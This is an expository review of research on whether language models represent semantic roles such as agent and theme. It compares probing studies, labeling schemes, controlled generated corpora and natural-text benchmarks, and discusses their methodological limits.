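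They also analyzed GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, while it carried out tasks such as turning active sentences into passives. Slots tailored to each task imitated the model's vectors best, and editing these slots changed its answers as intended in 90% of cases on average. An edit could, for example, move an adjective from the object to the subject. GPT-OSS therefore uses the difference between subject and object. In the passive task, however, every input sentence was active, so its subject was also the agent.

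*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, by Zhang and McCoy (2026), comes closest to testing SAEs on semantic roles. They generated sentences such as "The actor will see the chef" from 77 occupations and five verbs, then trained top-k SAEs on the sentence vectors of six models. Their answer key consists of pairs such as "actor as subject" and "chef as object". For each pair, they measured how often a latent is more active on a sentence that contains the pair than on one that doesn't. An unrelated latent would score 50%.

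| Model | Top-k SAE | SAE trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8% | 99.4% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6% | 97.3% |
| OLMo2-13B | 94.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 99.5% |

In every model, the SAEs trained with labels had latents that captured these pairs almost perfectly. In ModernBERT, the SAE trained without labels missed much of this information, although it explained 98% of the variation in the vectors, slightly more than the SAE trained with labels. The vectors contained the information, so the gap comes from what the SAE learned without labels.

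Zhang and McCoy's SAE corpus has no passives, so "actor as subject" and "actor as agent" label the same sentences. But they used a passive in an intervention experiment, where a model had to continue "The actor will see the student. The student will be seen by the". Copying internal values from a run with "linguist" in place of "actor" could change the answer to "linguist". However, the model can produce the right word without representing who sees whom, by choosing the noun that appears only once. The small network from *InterpBench* that completes sentences about giving uses this shortcut.

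No published experiment seems to score SAE latents against agents and themes in both active and passive sentences. Griffiths and Musolesi identified agent-selective neurons using natural text, where the subject is usually also the agent. Adding passives to Zhang and McCoy's corpus would be an easy way to start. A latent that fires for "actor" as the subject of an active sentence follows the agent if it also fires in "The chef will be seen by the actor", and the subject if it fires instead in "The actor will be seen by the chef". An SAE might also have separate latents for the actor in each of these positions, so that no single latent would match the agent well, even if the model could combine them to work out who did what.

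## What does a fixed list of roles leave out?

Roles that are "known by construction" are known relative to the list that the designer chose. A generator can guarantee that "the doctor" filled its agent slot, but a person decided that the slot would exist and which verbs would use it. In COGS, Emma is the agent of "Emma slept" and Ava is the agent of "Ava saw the ball", although sleeping and seeing involve little action. A designer with a longer list could correctly give both of them a role other than agent.

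Designers also choose which cues to keep out of their sentences. A model may depend on exactly those cues when it processes ordinary text.

### Being an agent is a matter of degree

A good list of roles would be short enough to allow general rules and long enough to cover every participant of every verb. Linguists have struggled to find one. Levin (2019), in *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'*, explains the alternative that the linguist David Dowty proposed in 1991. Dowty replaced the agent and the patient with two clusters of properties, which he called proto-roles. The meaning of a verb guarantees some of these properties for each participant:

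| Proto-Agent | Proto-Patient |
|---|---|
| takes part on purpose | changes state |
| is aware of something or perceives it | is used up, created or covered bit by bit, like the cake in "eat the cake" |
| causes an event or a change in another participant | is causally affected by another participant |
| moves relative to another participant | stays still relative to another participant |
| exists independently of the event | does not exist independently of the event |

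Dowty wasn't sure that the last pair belonged on the list. If we leave it out, the subjects of these sentences have very different claims to being agents:

| Sentence | Proto-Agent properties of the subject |
|---|---|
| The spy assassinated the king. | all four |
| The spy feared the king. | awareness |
| The runner entered the stadium. | movement |
| The sun burns John. | causation |

The last sentence comes from the instructions to annotators in *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"* (2023), which give the sun as an example of an agent. In a grammar with only agents and themes, all four subjects would be agents. Yet the spy who fears, the runner and the sun share none of the four properties. They share only a grammatical relation to the verb, since each is the subject of an active sentence and would follow "by" in a passive one. A probe that finds the "agent" of such verbs in both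 actives and passives may have found only this relation.

Verb pairs like "fear" and "frighten" could show what a fixed list of roles leaves out. Dowty's rule is that the participant with the most Proto-Agent properties becomes the subject and the one with the most Proto-Patient properties becomes the object. If the two are about equal, either can be the subject, so English has both "The child fears the dog" and "The dog frightens the child". A grammar with two roles would label the child as the agent in the first sentence and the theme in the second. A model might correctly represent the child as the one who feels fear in both, but a probe trained on the two-role labels would miss this.

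Other verbs have a participant that is only partly an agent. In "Kim and Sandy hugged", both people want the hug, but in "Kim hugged Sandy", Sandy may not. Labeling Sandy as "theme" doesn't show whether Sandy wanted the hug.

People seem to think of roles in terms of such properties. In *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects*, Kako (2006) asked participants to rate these properties for the subjects and objects of ordinary verbs. Subjects got higher ratings for the agent properties and objects for the patient properties. According to Levin, the pattern also held for nonsense verbs, in sentences such as "The rom mecked the zarg". English speakers can therefore use grammar alone to infer something about who acted.

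Dowty's list also has problems. Its properties overlap, since only someone who is aware can act on purpose. His rule counts them equally, although he suspected that causation matters most in choosing a subject. But Levin also reports evidence that short lists of roles lose a lot of detail. When Reisinger and colleagues collected ratings of these properties for a large corpus, a few combinations were common, but the vast majority occurred only a few times.

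### One sentence, several sets of labels

Linguists have built large databases of roles, and they disagree even about a simple sentence like "I saw a cat":

| Scheme | "I" | "a cat" | How the scheme defines roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | agent | theme | three roles for all verbs |
| PropBank | Arg0 | Arg1 | numbered roles, with Arg0 close to Proto-Agent and Arg1 to Proto-Patient |
| VerbNet | Experiencer | Stimulus | about 30 roles, assigned by classes of verbs with similar grammar |
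| FrameNet | Perceiver_passive | Phenomenon | separate roles for each type of situation |

In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) tested whether the choice of scheme changes what a probe appears to find. They used a multilingual version of BERT and the same set of about 11,300 English sentences each time, and changed only the labels, which came from PropBank, VerbNet or FrameNet. The data contained 5 different PropBank roles, 23 VerbNet roles and 189 FrameNet roles.

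Their probe received a vector for the verb and a vector for the noun. Each was a weighted average of that word's vectors from all of BERT's layers, and the probe learned the weights wₗ during training. To summarize which layers it relied on, they calculated

center of gravity = Σₗ l × wₗ,

where l is the number of the layer. They calculated this separately for verbs and nouns, and repeated the experiment with about 2,800 German sentences:

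| Scheme | Verb, English | Noun, English | Verb, German | Noun, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5.47 | 6.11 | 5.18 | 6.12 |
| VerbNet | 4.28 | 6.05 | 5.24 | 6.06 |
| FrameNet | 4.36 | 6.16 | 5.13 | 5.75 |

For English nouns, the choice of labeling scheme made almost no difference to which layers the probe used. For English verbs, switching from PropBank to VerbNet moved the center of those layers down by more than a layer. With PropBank labels, the probe used roughly the same layers of the verb's representation as a probe for syntactic relations (5.36). With VerbNet and FrameNet labels, it relied more on lower layers, which carry information about the verb's identity.

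This makes sense because the probe needs information about the kind of verb to distinguish "Experiencer" from "Agent". English PropBank uses its numbers in much the same way for all verbs, so the probe needs less information about the verb. German PropBank is a good check on this explanation because its numbers, which were derived from FrameNet labels, are consistent only within each type of situation. As expected, its results resemble those for the other two schemes.

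A researcher who used only English PropBank might conclude that BERT handles the verb's part in semantic roles at the same stage as syntax, while one who used FrameNet might place it earlier. Each conclusion would reflect the information that the labels require. The shift is also modest, at one layer out of twelve, and the weights show only where a probe finds useful information, which may not be where BERT works out the roles.

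The probes labeled 96% of the English roles correctly with PropBank, 94% with VerbNet and 92% with FrameNet. These scores aren't directly comparable, because it's easier to guess from a short list. Probes on an untrained BERT scored 67% with PropBank but only 18% with FrameNet.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych also trained probes to predict people's ratings of individual properties. The probes explained 78% of the variation in ratings for awareness and 75% for acting on purpose, but 37% for changing state and 11% for being destroyed. Someone who probed only for "agent" and "patient" would miss these differences. The high score for awareness should be read with some caution, because a probe could predict awareness from the noun alone. For example, a lawyer is aware of things in almost any sentence, while a stone never is. Probes did much worse on an untrained BERT, but its random vectors don't place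 "lawyer" near "doctor", so this comparison can't rule out that the probe relied on the noun.

Griffiths and Musolesi used questions in ordinary English, such as "Who took a walk?", instead of a fixed list of roles. But to look for neurons that respond to agents, they still had to decide which questions were about agents.

A generated corpus could easily include several sets of labels. The designer could list the properties that each verb guarantees for each participant, and the program could attach them to every sentence. If a probe's results held under every set of labels, they would depend less on one designer's choices.

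### How often do the words give the answer away?

A balanced corpus removes three clues that readers of ordinary sentences use to identify roles: animacy (whether a noun refers to a living being), plausibility (chefs chop onions, not the reverse) and typical word order (the agent usually comes first).

Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, measured how well people can infer the doer from the words alone. They reduced clauses from natural text to a subject, a verb and an object, such as "dog", "chewed" and "bone". They showed the nouns in random order, without grammatical endings, and asked participants which noun was the doer.

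About 300 English speakers chose the subject of the original clause in roughly 89% of cases, and 79 Russian speakers did so in 87%. Small neural networks given only word vectors reached a median accuracy of 87% on text in 30 languages. In some of these languages, words still had endings that helped the networks, but accuracy on English was also between 82% and 91%.

Animacy mattered a lot. The easiest clauses had an animate subject and an inanimate object ("guys cooked food"). The hardest had the reverse, and made up about 5% of the English sample. Clauses with two animate nouns made up only about 10%, and fell in between because many of them are reversible, like "Petrarch meets Laura". Corpora about doctors, lawyers and students consist entirely of clauses with two animate nouns.

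The 89% could be too low or too high as an estimate of how often word meaning reveals the agent. Mahowald and colleagues asked participants for the doer but counted the grammatical subject as correct. One of their items was "shops have owners", where nobody does anything and "owners" seems a reasonable choice. Some of the errors may come from treating every subject as an agent. But participants knew the three words belonged together, while a reader of a long sentence first has to work out which nouns go with which verb.

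The sample also excluded clauses with pronouns, which were about 85% of the total. In a smaller sample of those, 66% contained a form such as "he" or "them" that reveals whether the pronoun is a subject or an object. If people can guess the rest as well as they guessed the clauses with two nouns, word order is unnecessary in

0.15 × 0.88 + 0.85 × (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.88) ≈ 0.95,

or 95% of all these clauses. This higher figure no longer measures word meaning alone, because the difference between "he" and "him" is itself grammar.

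### Grammar for the difficult cases

If word meaning usually reveals a noun's grammatical role, a language model could rely on it most of the time and use grammar when it fails. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters*, looked for this pattern in BERT and GPT-2. They trained probes to distinguish subjects from objects in ordinary sentences, using 864 of each. Then they tested the probes separately on nouns in typical roles and nouns in unusual ones, such as inanimate subjects.

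The probes were accurate in every layer for typical nouns, but only after the middle layers for unusual ones. Because most nouns in natural text have typical roles, the average accuracy over all nouns was high in every layer. A researcher who saw only the average would conclude that BERT's lowest layers already distinguish subjects from objects.

Part of this contrast follows from how Papadimitriou and colleagues defined a typical noun, as one that a probe could classify correctly from its word vector alone. Accuracy therefore had to start high for typical nouns and low for unusual ones. The definition did not require accuracy on unusual nouns to rise in later layers, so that rise is the real finding.

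They also swapped subjects and objects to get sentences like "The onion chopped the chef", which have the same words as the originals. In the higher layers, the probes classified the nouns correctly in both versions. When the researchers scrambled the words so that none moved more than two places, accuracy on unusual nouns fell nearly to chance. The models must therefore use more exact information about word order than a noun's approximate position.

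A small example shows why these findings matter for balanced corpora. Suppose a model chooses the agent by adding a score for word meaning to a score for grammar. Positive scores favor the first noun and negative ones the second:

| Sentence | Meaning | Grammar | Total | Model's answer | Answer without the grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chef chopped the onion. | +3 | +2 | +5 | chef | chef |
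| The lawyer helped the doctor. | 0 | +2 | +2 | lawyer | undecided |
| The onion chopped the chef. | −3 | +2 | −1 | chef | chef |

This model would get every sentence in a balanced corpus right. If we removed its grammar score, it would fail, so we would correctly conclude that it uses grammar to find the agent. But the same intervention wouldn't change its answer for the sentence about the chef and the onion. The model also gives the wrong answer when meaning and grammar conflict. A balanced corpus shows that the model can use grammar, but not how much weight grammar has when other cues are present.

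### Sentences of invented words

Researchers can also remove word meaning by inventing words. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) took natural English sentences with known syntax trees and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had matching endings, as in "I povicated your briticists very much". Each new sentence has the same tree as the original, so a probe that responds only to syntax should do equally well on both.

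They trained two kinds of probe on normal sentences, using vectors from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. One kind predicts which words are directly linked in the tree. Its accuracy was on average 15.4 percentage points lower on the invented words. With BERT's vectors, it still did 20.4 points better than with word vectors that contained no information about the rest of the sentence.

The other kind of probe predicts how far apart two words are in the tree. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell measured how well its predictions correlated with the true distances. On normal sentences, BERT's correlation was 0.078 higher than a simple method's, which ignores the words and predicts the most common links for a sentence of that length. With invented words, the difference fell to 0.037. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a method that links each word to the next one.

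Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded from the drop that the probes had used word meaning to guess the syntax, which would mean the scores on normal sentences were too high as a measure of syntactic knowledge. But the models themselves may also process sentences with invented words worse, because they have never seen words like "povicated". Papadimitriou and colleagues raise this concern and prefer unusual combinations of real words. The probes had also been trained only on normal sentences. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell accept that the weakness may lie in the probes, and say that a fair test of the models would also train the probes on invented words, but they didn't have enough of these words to do so.

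Later experiments suggest that surprise alone is not the cause. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested similar probes on natural text and on 80,000 generated sentences. A word's predictability to the language model had little effect on whether a probe linked it correctly, but distance had a large effect. When adverbs separated the subject from the verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes often linked "moves" to "cat".

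An unexpected real word still differs from an invented one. "Onion" is surprising as the subject of "chopped", but the model has learned that it is a noun and which words it usually goes with. Both results would make sense if the probes relied on such general knowledge about individual words, which is available in a strange sentence but not when the words are invented. Invented words may also disrupt the models, and the results on predictability don't rule this out.

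In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) gave six language models ten example sentences, each marked correct or incorrect, and asked them to judge whether another was correct. Some sentences followed real grammar, while others followed artificial rules such as "put 'doesn't' in a fixed position". For each grammar, the researchers selected the 1% of neurons that seemed to matter most. They then repeated the experiment with every English word replaced by an invented one.

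Many of the neurons that mattered for English grammar also mattered for the version with invented words. Replacing the activity of the English grammar neurons with its average value lowered accuracy on the invented version too, so the models seem to process invented words partly with the same components. But their accuracy was closer to chance on the invented version than on English, so the unfamiliar words did cause problems.

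This test may provide less evidence about syntax than it appears to. The researchers made incorrect English sentences by swapping the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a". A model could detect every such error by noticing that the sentence ends in "a" or "the". With invented words, it could learn from the ten examples which words never come last. The shared neurons might help check the last word instead of analyzing the structure of the sentence.

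### When is it enough to isolate one cue?

Researchers who use balanced sentences know that these sentences are unusual. Denning and colleagues chose reversible sentences because abilities that seem reliable on natural text can break down in controlled tests. They wanted to know whether models trained only to predict words can work out roles from grammar. Sentences that let a model guess the roles from word meaning can't answer that question, however common they are, because they don't separate the effect of grammar from the effect of meaning.

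Dawlah and colleagues designed their sentences to do this. Each noun appears as agent and as patient, and in first and second position:

| | The doctor comes first | The doctor comes second |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor is the agent | The doctor treated the lawyer. | The lawyer was treated by the doctor. |
| The doctor is the patient | The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | The lawyer treated the doctor. |

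Suppose a model's tendency to name the doctor as the agent is the sum of three parts: r if the doctor is the agent, p if the doctor comes first, and a constant m for the plausibility of doctors treating people. The top row then averages r + p/2 + m, and the bottom row averages p/2 + m. The difference is r, so the effects of position and plausibility cancel even though "doctor" and "treated" are a typical pair.

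If a model used roles correctly in actives but guessed in passives, the average difference would be smaller but still positive, which could hide the failure. Dawlah and colleagues therefore also used other structures, such as relative clauses, and counted an effect as evidence that a model links people to roles only if it appeared in at least two structures. They found that linear probes could read the roles almost perfectly from the full internal vectors of three recent models, including for noun pairs the probes had not seen in training.

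Isolating a cue in this way is enough to test whether a model can use grammar to identify roles. It is also enough to test an interpretability method on a small network trained only on the balanced corpus. Such a network has never learned that chefs chop onions, so the corpus removes nothing it normally relies on, and the sentences resemble those it was trained on.

A fixed list of roles is not enough when researchers want to know how a model finds the agent in ordinary text. Mahowald and colleagues warn against ignoring how often readers can identify the agent from word meaning alone. To measure how a model combines word meaning and grammar, researchers would have to compare sentences in which the two agree, sentences in which they conflict, and sentences in which word meaning is neutral. They would also have to intervene on the model in all three cases. If removing the model's information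 about grammar changed its answers only in the neutral and conflicting sentences, that would be good evidence that it uses grammar mainly when word meaning isn't enough.

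## Do results on generated sentences carry over to natural ones?

Researchers usually study generated sentences to learn about models that process ordinary text. In ordinary text, a model can often identify the agent from several overlapping cues, but a generated corpus may contain only one of them. A result that is correct for the corpus may therefore not hold for news articles or product reviews.

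Whether results on generated sentences carry over to natural ones may depend on what researchers want to transfer. They might apply a probe trained on generated sentences to natural ones, use generated sentences to choose the best of several models, or use an explanation of a network, worked out on generated sentences, to explain how it handles natural ones. Only some of the tests of probes used sentences about agents and themes.

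### Puzzles with a missing sentence

A Blackbird Language Matrix is a puzzle in which the solver reads seven sentences that vary according to rules and chooses the eighth from a list. According to *Blackbird Language Matrices*, the idea comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes.

*BLM-s/lE* (Samo, Nastase and colleagues, 2023) used this format to study the spray/load alternation. The object is the wall in "The girl sprayed the wall with paint" and the paint in "The girl sprayed paint onto the wall". In both sentences, the girl is the agent, the paint is the theme and the wall is the location. A puzzle starts with one of these patterns and continues with six passives, such as "Paint was sprayed onto the wall by the girl". The solver has to find the other active pattern.

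Each wrong answer breaks a particular rule, so the solver's mistakes indicate which rules it failed to apply. For example, "The girl sprayed paint under the wall" has an unsuitable preposition, and "The wall sprayed the girl with paint" puts the wall in the agent's position. In *Building structured synthetic datasets*, Merlo, Samo and colleagues also allow for answers that don't continue the sequence because they have the wrong number of participants.

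The sentences in these puzzles are partly natural. For each of 30 verbs, Samo and colleagues started from a real sentence, often from an Amazon review ("I spritz the fish with low-fat oil"). They then had a language model suggest other nouns and selected the suitable ones by hand. All the sentences in the easiest puzzles use the same words, while the verb and the nouns change from sentence to sentence in the hardest.

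In *Blackbird Language Matrices Tasks for Generalization*, Merlo, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that a small network solved the puzzles fairly well using sentence vectors from ELECTRA, a relative of BERT. When trained only on puzzles with constant words, it reached an F1 of 0.80 on puzzles with changing words. Training on puzzles with changing words raised this to 0.93, so more variety in the training sentences helped. *Blackbird Language Matrices* later reported only that F1 exceeded 0.40 in the harder of these two settings, with sentence vectors computed differently.

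The most common mistakes were answers like "The wall sprayed the girl with paint", which have the right structure but the wrong roles. This fits Denning and colleagues' finding that sentence vectors reflect syntax more than roles.

### Generated and natural passives

Samo and Merlo (2026), in *Comparing Natural and Synthetic Structured Data*, built puzzles about the passive in French and Italian, one set from generated sentences and one from natural ones. Each puzzle varies the voice, the number of participants mentioned, and whether the sentence is a question or a statement. This gives eight combinations, and the solver has to supply the last. Here are two of their French puzzles in English translation:

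| Structure | Generated | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Active question, two participants | Does the boy throw the stone? | What does the acronym NASA mean? |
| Active statement, two participants | The team congratulates the winner. | Their album No Dice obtained an excellent reception. |
| Active question, one participant | Does the team cost? | How long does the journey from Tokyo to Niigata take? |
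| Active statement, one participant | The singer sings. | Bryon Anthony McCane was born in 1976 … |
| Passive question, two participants | How is the scene described by the writer? | Who were rotary engines produced by? |
| Passive statement, two participants | A book is written by the author. | Uber was founded by Garrett Camp … in 2009. |
| Passive question, one participant | When was the music composed? | In which French province is cognac produced? |
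| Passive statement, one participant (the answer) | The data were analyzed. | The castle is then sold several times. |

For the generated puzzles, Samo and Merlo asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for simple English sentences that use common words. The model rewrote each one in the eight structures and translated the results into French and Italian. A native Italian speaker proficient in French checked the translations and corrected 43 of the 4,000 French sentences and 64 of the 4,000 Italian ones.

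The natural sentences came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in many languages in which linguists have marked grammatical relations using a common scheme. The French and Italian texts include news, blogs, encyclopedia entries and legal documents. Samo and Merlo searched them for sentences with a single verb and the required structure.

They made 2,000 puzzles of each type in each language and used 80% for training. Their method works like this:

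1. ELECTRA converts every sentence into a vector by averaging the vectors of its word pieces.
2. A small network receives the vectors of the seven given sentences, joined end to end, and outputs one vector as its prediction of the missing sentence.
3. The program compares this prediction with the vectors of five possible answers and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity.

During training, the network adjusts its weights to reduce

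loss = Σ max(0, 1 − cos(prediction, correct answer) + cos(prediction, wrong answer)),

where the sum runs over the wrong answers. A wrong answer adds to the loss unless the correct answer's similarity to the prediction is at least 1 higher. ELECTRA itself doesn't change, so the small network acts as a probe.

With versions of ELECTRA trained on French or Italian, F1 was as follows:

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | French | Italian |
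|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Generated | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Natural | Natural | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Generated | Natural | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Networks trained on generated sentences did only slightly better on natural ones than random guessing among five answers, which would score about 0.20. Transfer in the other direction worked much better. In Italian, networks trained on natural puzzles did about as well on generated puzzles as on natural ones, and in French they did better on the generated ones.

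A network trained on natural puzzles reached 0.62 and 0.77 using ELECTRA's vectors, so the vectors can't be the main reason for the low scores. The networks trained on generated puzzles must have learned something that works only for generated sentences. Yao and Koller's role probe failed for a similar reason on structures missing from its training sentences. Tests on generated sentences alone would have given a nearly perfect result.

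### Is naturalness what matters?

Samo and Merlo conclude that generated sentences let a network rely on artifacts, while the variety of natural sentences encourages it to learn the abstract pattern. Their results support the claim about artifacts well, but it is less clear that the networks trained on natural sentences learned the puzzle's pattern.

Every puzzle in the experiment follows the same template, so the correct answer is always a passive statement without an agent. A network could ignore the seven given sentences and always output the vector of a typical passive of this kind. Replacing those sentences with random ones would show whether the network uses them, but Samo and Merlo report no such control.

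The generated sentences also contain only the participants, the verb and any question words. A passive statement without an agent therefore ends in a participle, as in "Les données ont été analysées" ("The data were analyzed"). The wrong answers in the examples end in a noun, an active verb or a question mark. A network could learn to look for a statement that ends in a participle, but this rule would fail for "Le château est ensuite vendu plusieurs fois" ("The castle is then sold several times").

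Repeated sentences may also have improved performance on the generated puzzles. Samo and Merlo had only 500 generated sentences for each structure, so each correct answer must appear about four times on average across 2,000 puzzles. They kept the training and test puzzles separate, but the same sentence can appear in both.

Generated and natural sentences also differ in length. In the generated sentence "La langue est apprise par l'étudiant" ("The language is learned by the student"), two of the seven words form the passive verb. In a natural sentence with the same structure, about works directed by three people, only two of the 18 words form the passive verb, and most of the others identify those people. Because the sentence vector is an average, signs of the passive probably influence it less in long sentences. A network trained only on short sentences might therefore not recognize a passive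 in a long one, but a network that learned to detect the weaker signs would easily detect the passive in short sentences.

This could explain why transfer works better in one direction, even if natural sentences have no special advantage. Generated sentences with added names, dates and adverbs might train the network as well as natural ones. The gain from 0.80 to 0.93 on the spray/load puzzles shows that varied wording can help even when all puzzles come from the same generator.

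The role labels are a different problem. Samo and Merlo counted every subject of an active sentence as an agent, including the acronym in the NASA question, the journey from Tokyo to Niigata, and the man who was born in 1976. None of these does anything in its sentence. The labels probably have little effect on the scores, because the answer is a short passive no matter who acts in the other sentences. But that means the experiment tests whether a network can recognize a short passive, and we can't tell from its scores whether ELECTRA represents who did what.

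Samo and Merlo repeated the experiment with the standard version of ELECTRA, which they describe as multilingual, although Google trained it on English. A network trained on natural French puzzles with this version's vectors reached an F1 of 0.99 on generated French puzzles. If an English model is enough to solve the generated puzzles almost perfectly, those puzzles probably require little knowledge of French grammar.

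ELECTRA is also small and several years old, and larger models might narrow the gap. The experiment still shows that a perfect score on generated sentences is a poor predictor of how a probe will do on natural ones.

### Other probes tested on both kinds of text

A similar asymmetry appears in a task unrelated to grammar. *How Much is Left?* (2026) tests probes that predict how many more tokens (word pieces) a language model will write in its answer. It compares them with a simple baseline for the test data, such as always guessing the median. Across three models, probes trained on natural-language datasets beat this baseline in 10 of 18 tests on artificial tasks, but probes trained on artificial tasks beat it in none of 22 tests on natural-language data.

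In one case, a probe trained to predict length on a counting task was off by an average of 229 tokens when Llama 3.1 answered exam questions, compared with 172 for always guessing the median. Answers to a counting task probably have a very regular form, so a probe can learn to use progress through the count as a measure of length. Training on natural data doesn't guarantee transfer either, as the 10 successes out of 18 show.

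Some probes trained on generated sentences do transfer. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on a controlled dataset to decode spatial relations between objects. They did much better than chance on sentences with more varied wording, including some in Italian, Spanish and French. They also clearly beat probes on an untrained model. Adding or subtracting the probes' directions changed the probability of the correct word as expected, mostly in the middle layers. However, a language model wrote the varied sentences, which described the same kinds of scenes as the training data. This is good evidence of transfer to new wording, but text that people wrote for their own purposes could still be harder.

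*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) describes a probe that learned from templates to recognize what kind of response a sender wants. The probe then correctly classified all 23 test messages written by a person, such as "just got back from my first 5k, didn't stop once". With a sample this small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%. The researcher who designed the templates also wrote the messages, so they may resemble the templates more than messages from strangers would.

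These probes differ in many ways, so we can't tell from their results exactly when transfer will work. The polar probe results suggest that probes can handle new wording when the meaning stays the same. Text that differs in topic, length and sentence structure all at once is a much harder test.

### A grammar learned from natural text

If results on generated sentences transfer badly because the sentences are too simple, researchers can try to make them more like natural text while keeping the ground truth. In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema did this by having a program learn the grammar from real sentences. It learned from syntax trees that another program had produced for 500,000 sentences from BookCorpus, a large collection of books.

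Counting the rules in these trees gives a simple PCFG. Its categories are too broad, since a rule for "noun phrase" applies equally to subjects and objects, although "she" is common as a subject and "her" as an object. Jumelet and Zuidema therefore used a method called state splitting:

1. The program splits each category into subcategories.
2. It adjusts their probabilities to make the real sentences as likely as possible under the grammar.
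3. It merges subcategories again if keeping them separate hardly improves the fit.
4. It repeats the process, in this case for five cycles.

This turned 96 categories into 718. The final grammar has 54,497 different words and about 2.5 million rules, of which 2.2 million replace a category with a word. Jumelet and Zuidema used this grammar to generate 7.5 million training sentences.

The parser that produced the original trees makes mistakes, so some of the grammar's rules are odd. The trees of the generated sentences are still correct, because each one records the rules that produced its sentence, even if a linguist would have written different rules.

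To calculate how well a perfect model would predict this text, Jumelet and Zuidema used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln P(wordᵢ | the words before it))

A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely words. For natural text, nobody knows the lowest possible value. For generated text, the probability of the next word follows from the grammar:

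P(next word | words so far) = P(words so far plus next word) / P(words so far),

where P is the probability that a sentence begins with these words.

We can calculate the lowest possible perplexity by hand for the toy grammar of doctors, lawyers and students, with equal numbers of active and passive sentences. After "The doctor", the next word is "was" with probability 1/2, and "helped" or "followed" with probability 1/4 each. The uncertainty is 1.5 bits, so the lowest possible perplexity at this point is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and a model with a higher perplexity here hasn't fully learned the grammar.

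BERT and similar models predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. For them, Jumelet and Zuidema derived the corresponding formula:

P(word | all other words) = Σⱼ P(category j | all other words) × P(word | category j)

The grammar first determines how likely each category is in the gap, and then how likely that category is to produce the word. The table compares the lowest possible perplexity with what two small transformers achieved, and with the same designs trained and tested on the original sentences:

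| Task | Lowest possible on generated text | Model on generated text | Model on original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next word (GPT-2 design) | 183.1 | 192.8 | 115.0 |
| Predict a hidden word (DeBERTa design) | 63.9 | 71.1 | 41.1 |

The models' perplexity on generated text was within about 5% and 11% of the lowest possible. Their perplexity on the original text was much lower, even though they trained on only 500,000 original sentences, compared with 7.5 million generated ones. Poor learning can't explain the difference, because both models' perplexity on the original text was below the lowest possible perplexity on the generated text.

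The original text must therefore contain clues that the grammar lost. Jumelet and Zuidema found that short word sequences in the generated text resembled those in the original more closely than sequences from a simple PCFG did, but some links between words had still disappeared. Part of the difference may instead arise because the generated sentences tend to be shorter and offer less context. The lost links would matter for semantic roles, since they include those showing that chefs chop onions and not the reverse.

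Jumelet and Zuidema also trained a probe to identify parts of speech from the DeBERTa model's representations. They tested it on words missing from its training data, so it couldn't rely on memorizing which words are nouns. The probe reached about 90% accuracy, and part-of-speech information was available from around the third of the model's eight layers up to the last. In BERT, by contrast, the upper layers seem to carry more information about meaning. Jumelet and Zuidema take the difference as another sign that their generated text depends more on syntax than natural text does.

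Jumelet and Zuidema knew the true probabilities, which aren't available for natural text, so they could test whether the probe does worse where the model predicts words badly. It did, with a correlation of −0.51 between the probe's confidence in the right part of speech and the model's distance from the true probabilities. They infer that a competent model must represent parts of speech. But the correlation doesn't establish this, since rare words or unusual contexts could make both tasks harder. An intervention that removed the information about parts of speech would be a better test.

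This grammar also can't provide correct labels for agents and themes. Its categories come from syntax trees, and the program created the subcategories without naming them. Jumelet and Zuidema made generated text more realistic, but researchers would have to add semantic roles to the grammar to study who did what to whom.

### Do generated and natural benchmarks rank models alike?

Scores on generated sentences might still show which model is better, even if they are too high or too low. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* examines this for benchmarks that test whether models can combine familiar words and structures in new ways. It compares six models on 18 train-test splits of four datasets. COGS and SCAN are generated, while GeoQuery and Spider contain database questions written by people.

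The measure of agreement is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs

Six models form 15 pairs. If two benchmarks rank 12 pairs in the same order and three in the opposite order, τ is 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The averages were:

| Benchmarks compared | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Natural with natural | 0.54 |
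| Generated with generated | 0.22 |
| Generated with natural | 0.19 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.19 means that a generated and a natural benchmark rank only about 60% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Of all 153 pairs of benchmarks, only 10 had a τ of at least 0.7. Retraining the same models from different random starting weights gave an average τ of 0.76, so perfect agreement was not a realistic goal.

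Generated benchmarks agreed with each other hardly better than they agreed with natural ones, so the difference between generated and natural sentences can't fully explain the disagreement. Much of it seems to come from SCAN, whose short commands are far simpler than the sentences in the other datasets. Eight of the ten generated benchmarks are versions of SCAN, so 28 of the 45 comparisons between generated benchmarks compare one version of SCAN with another.

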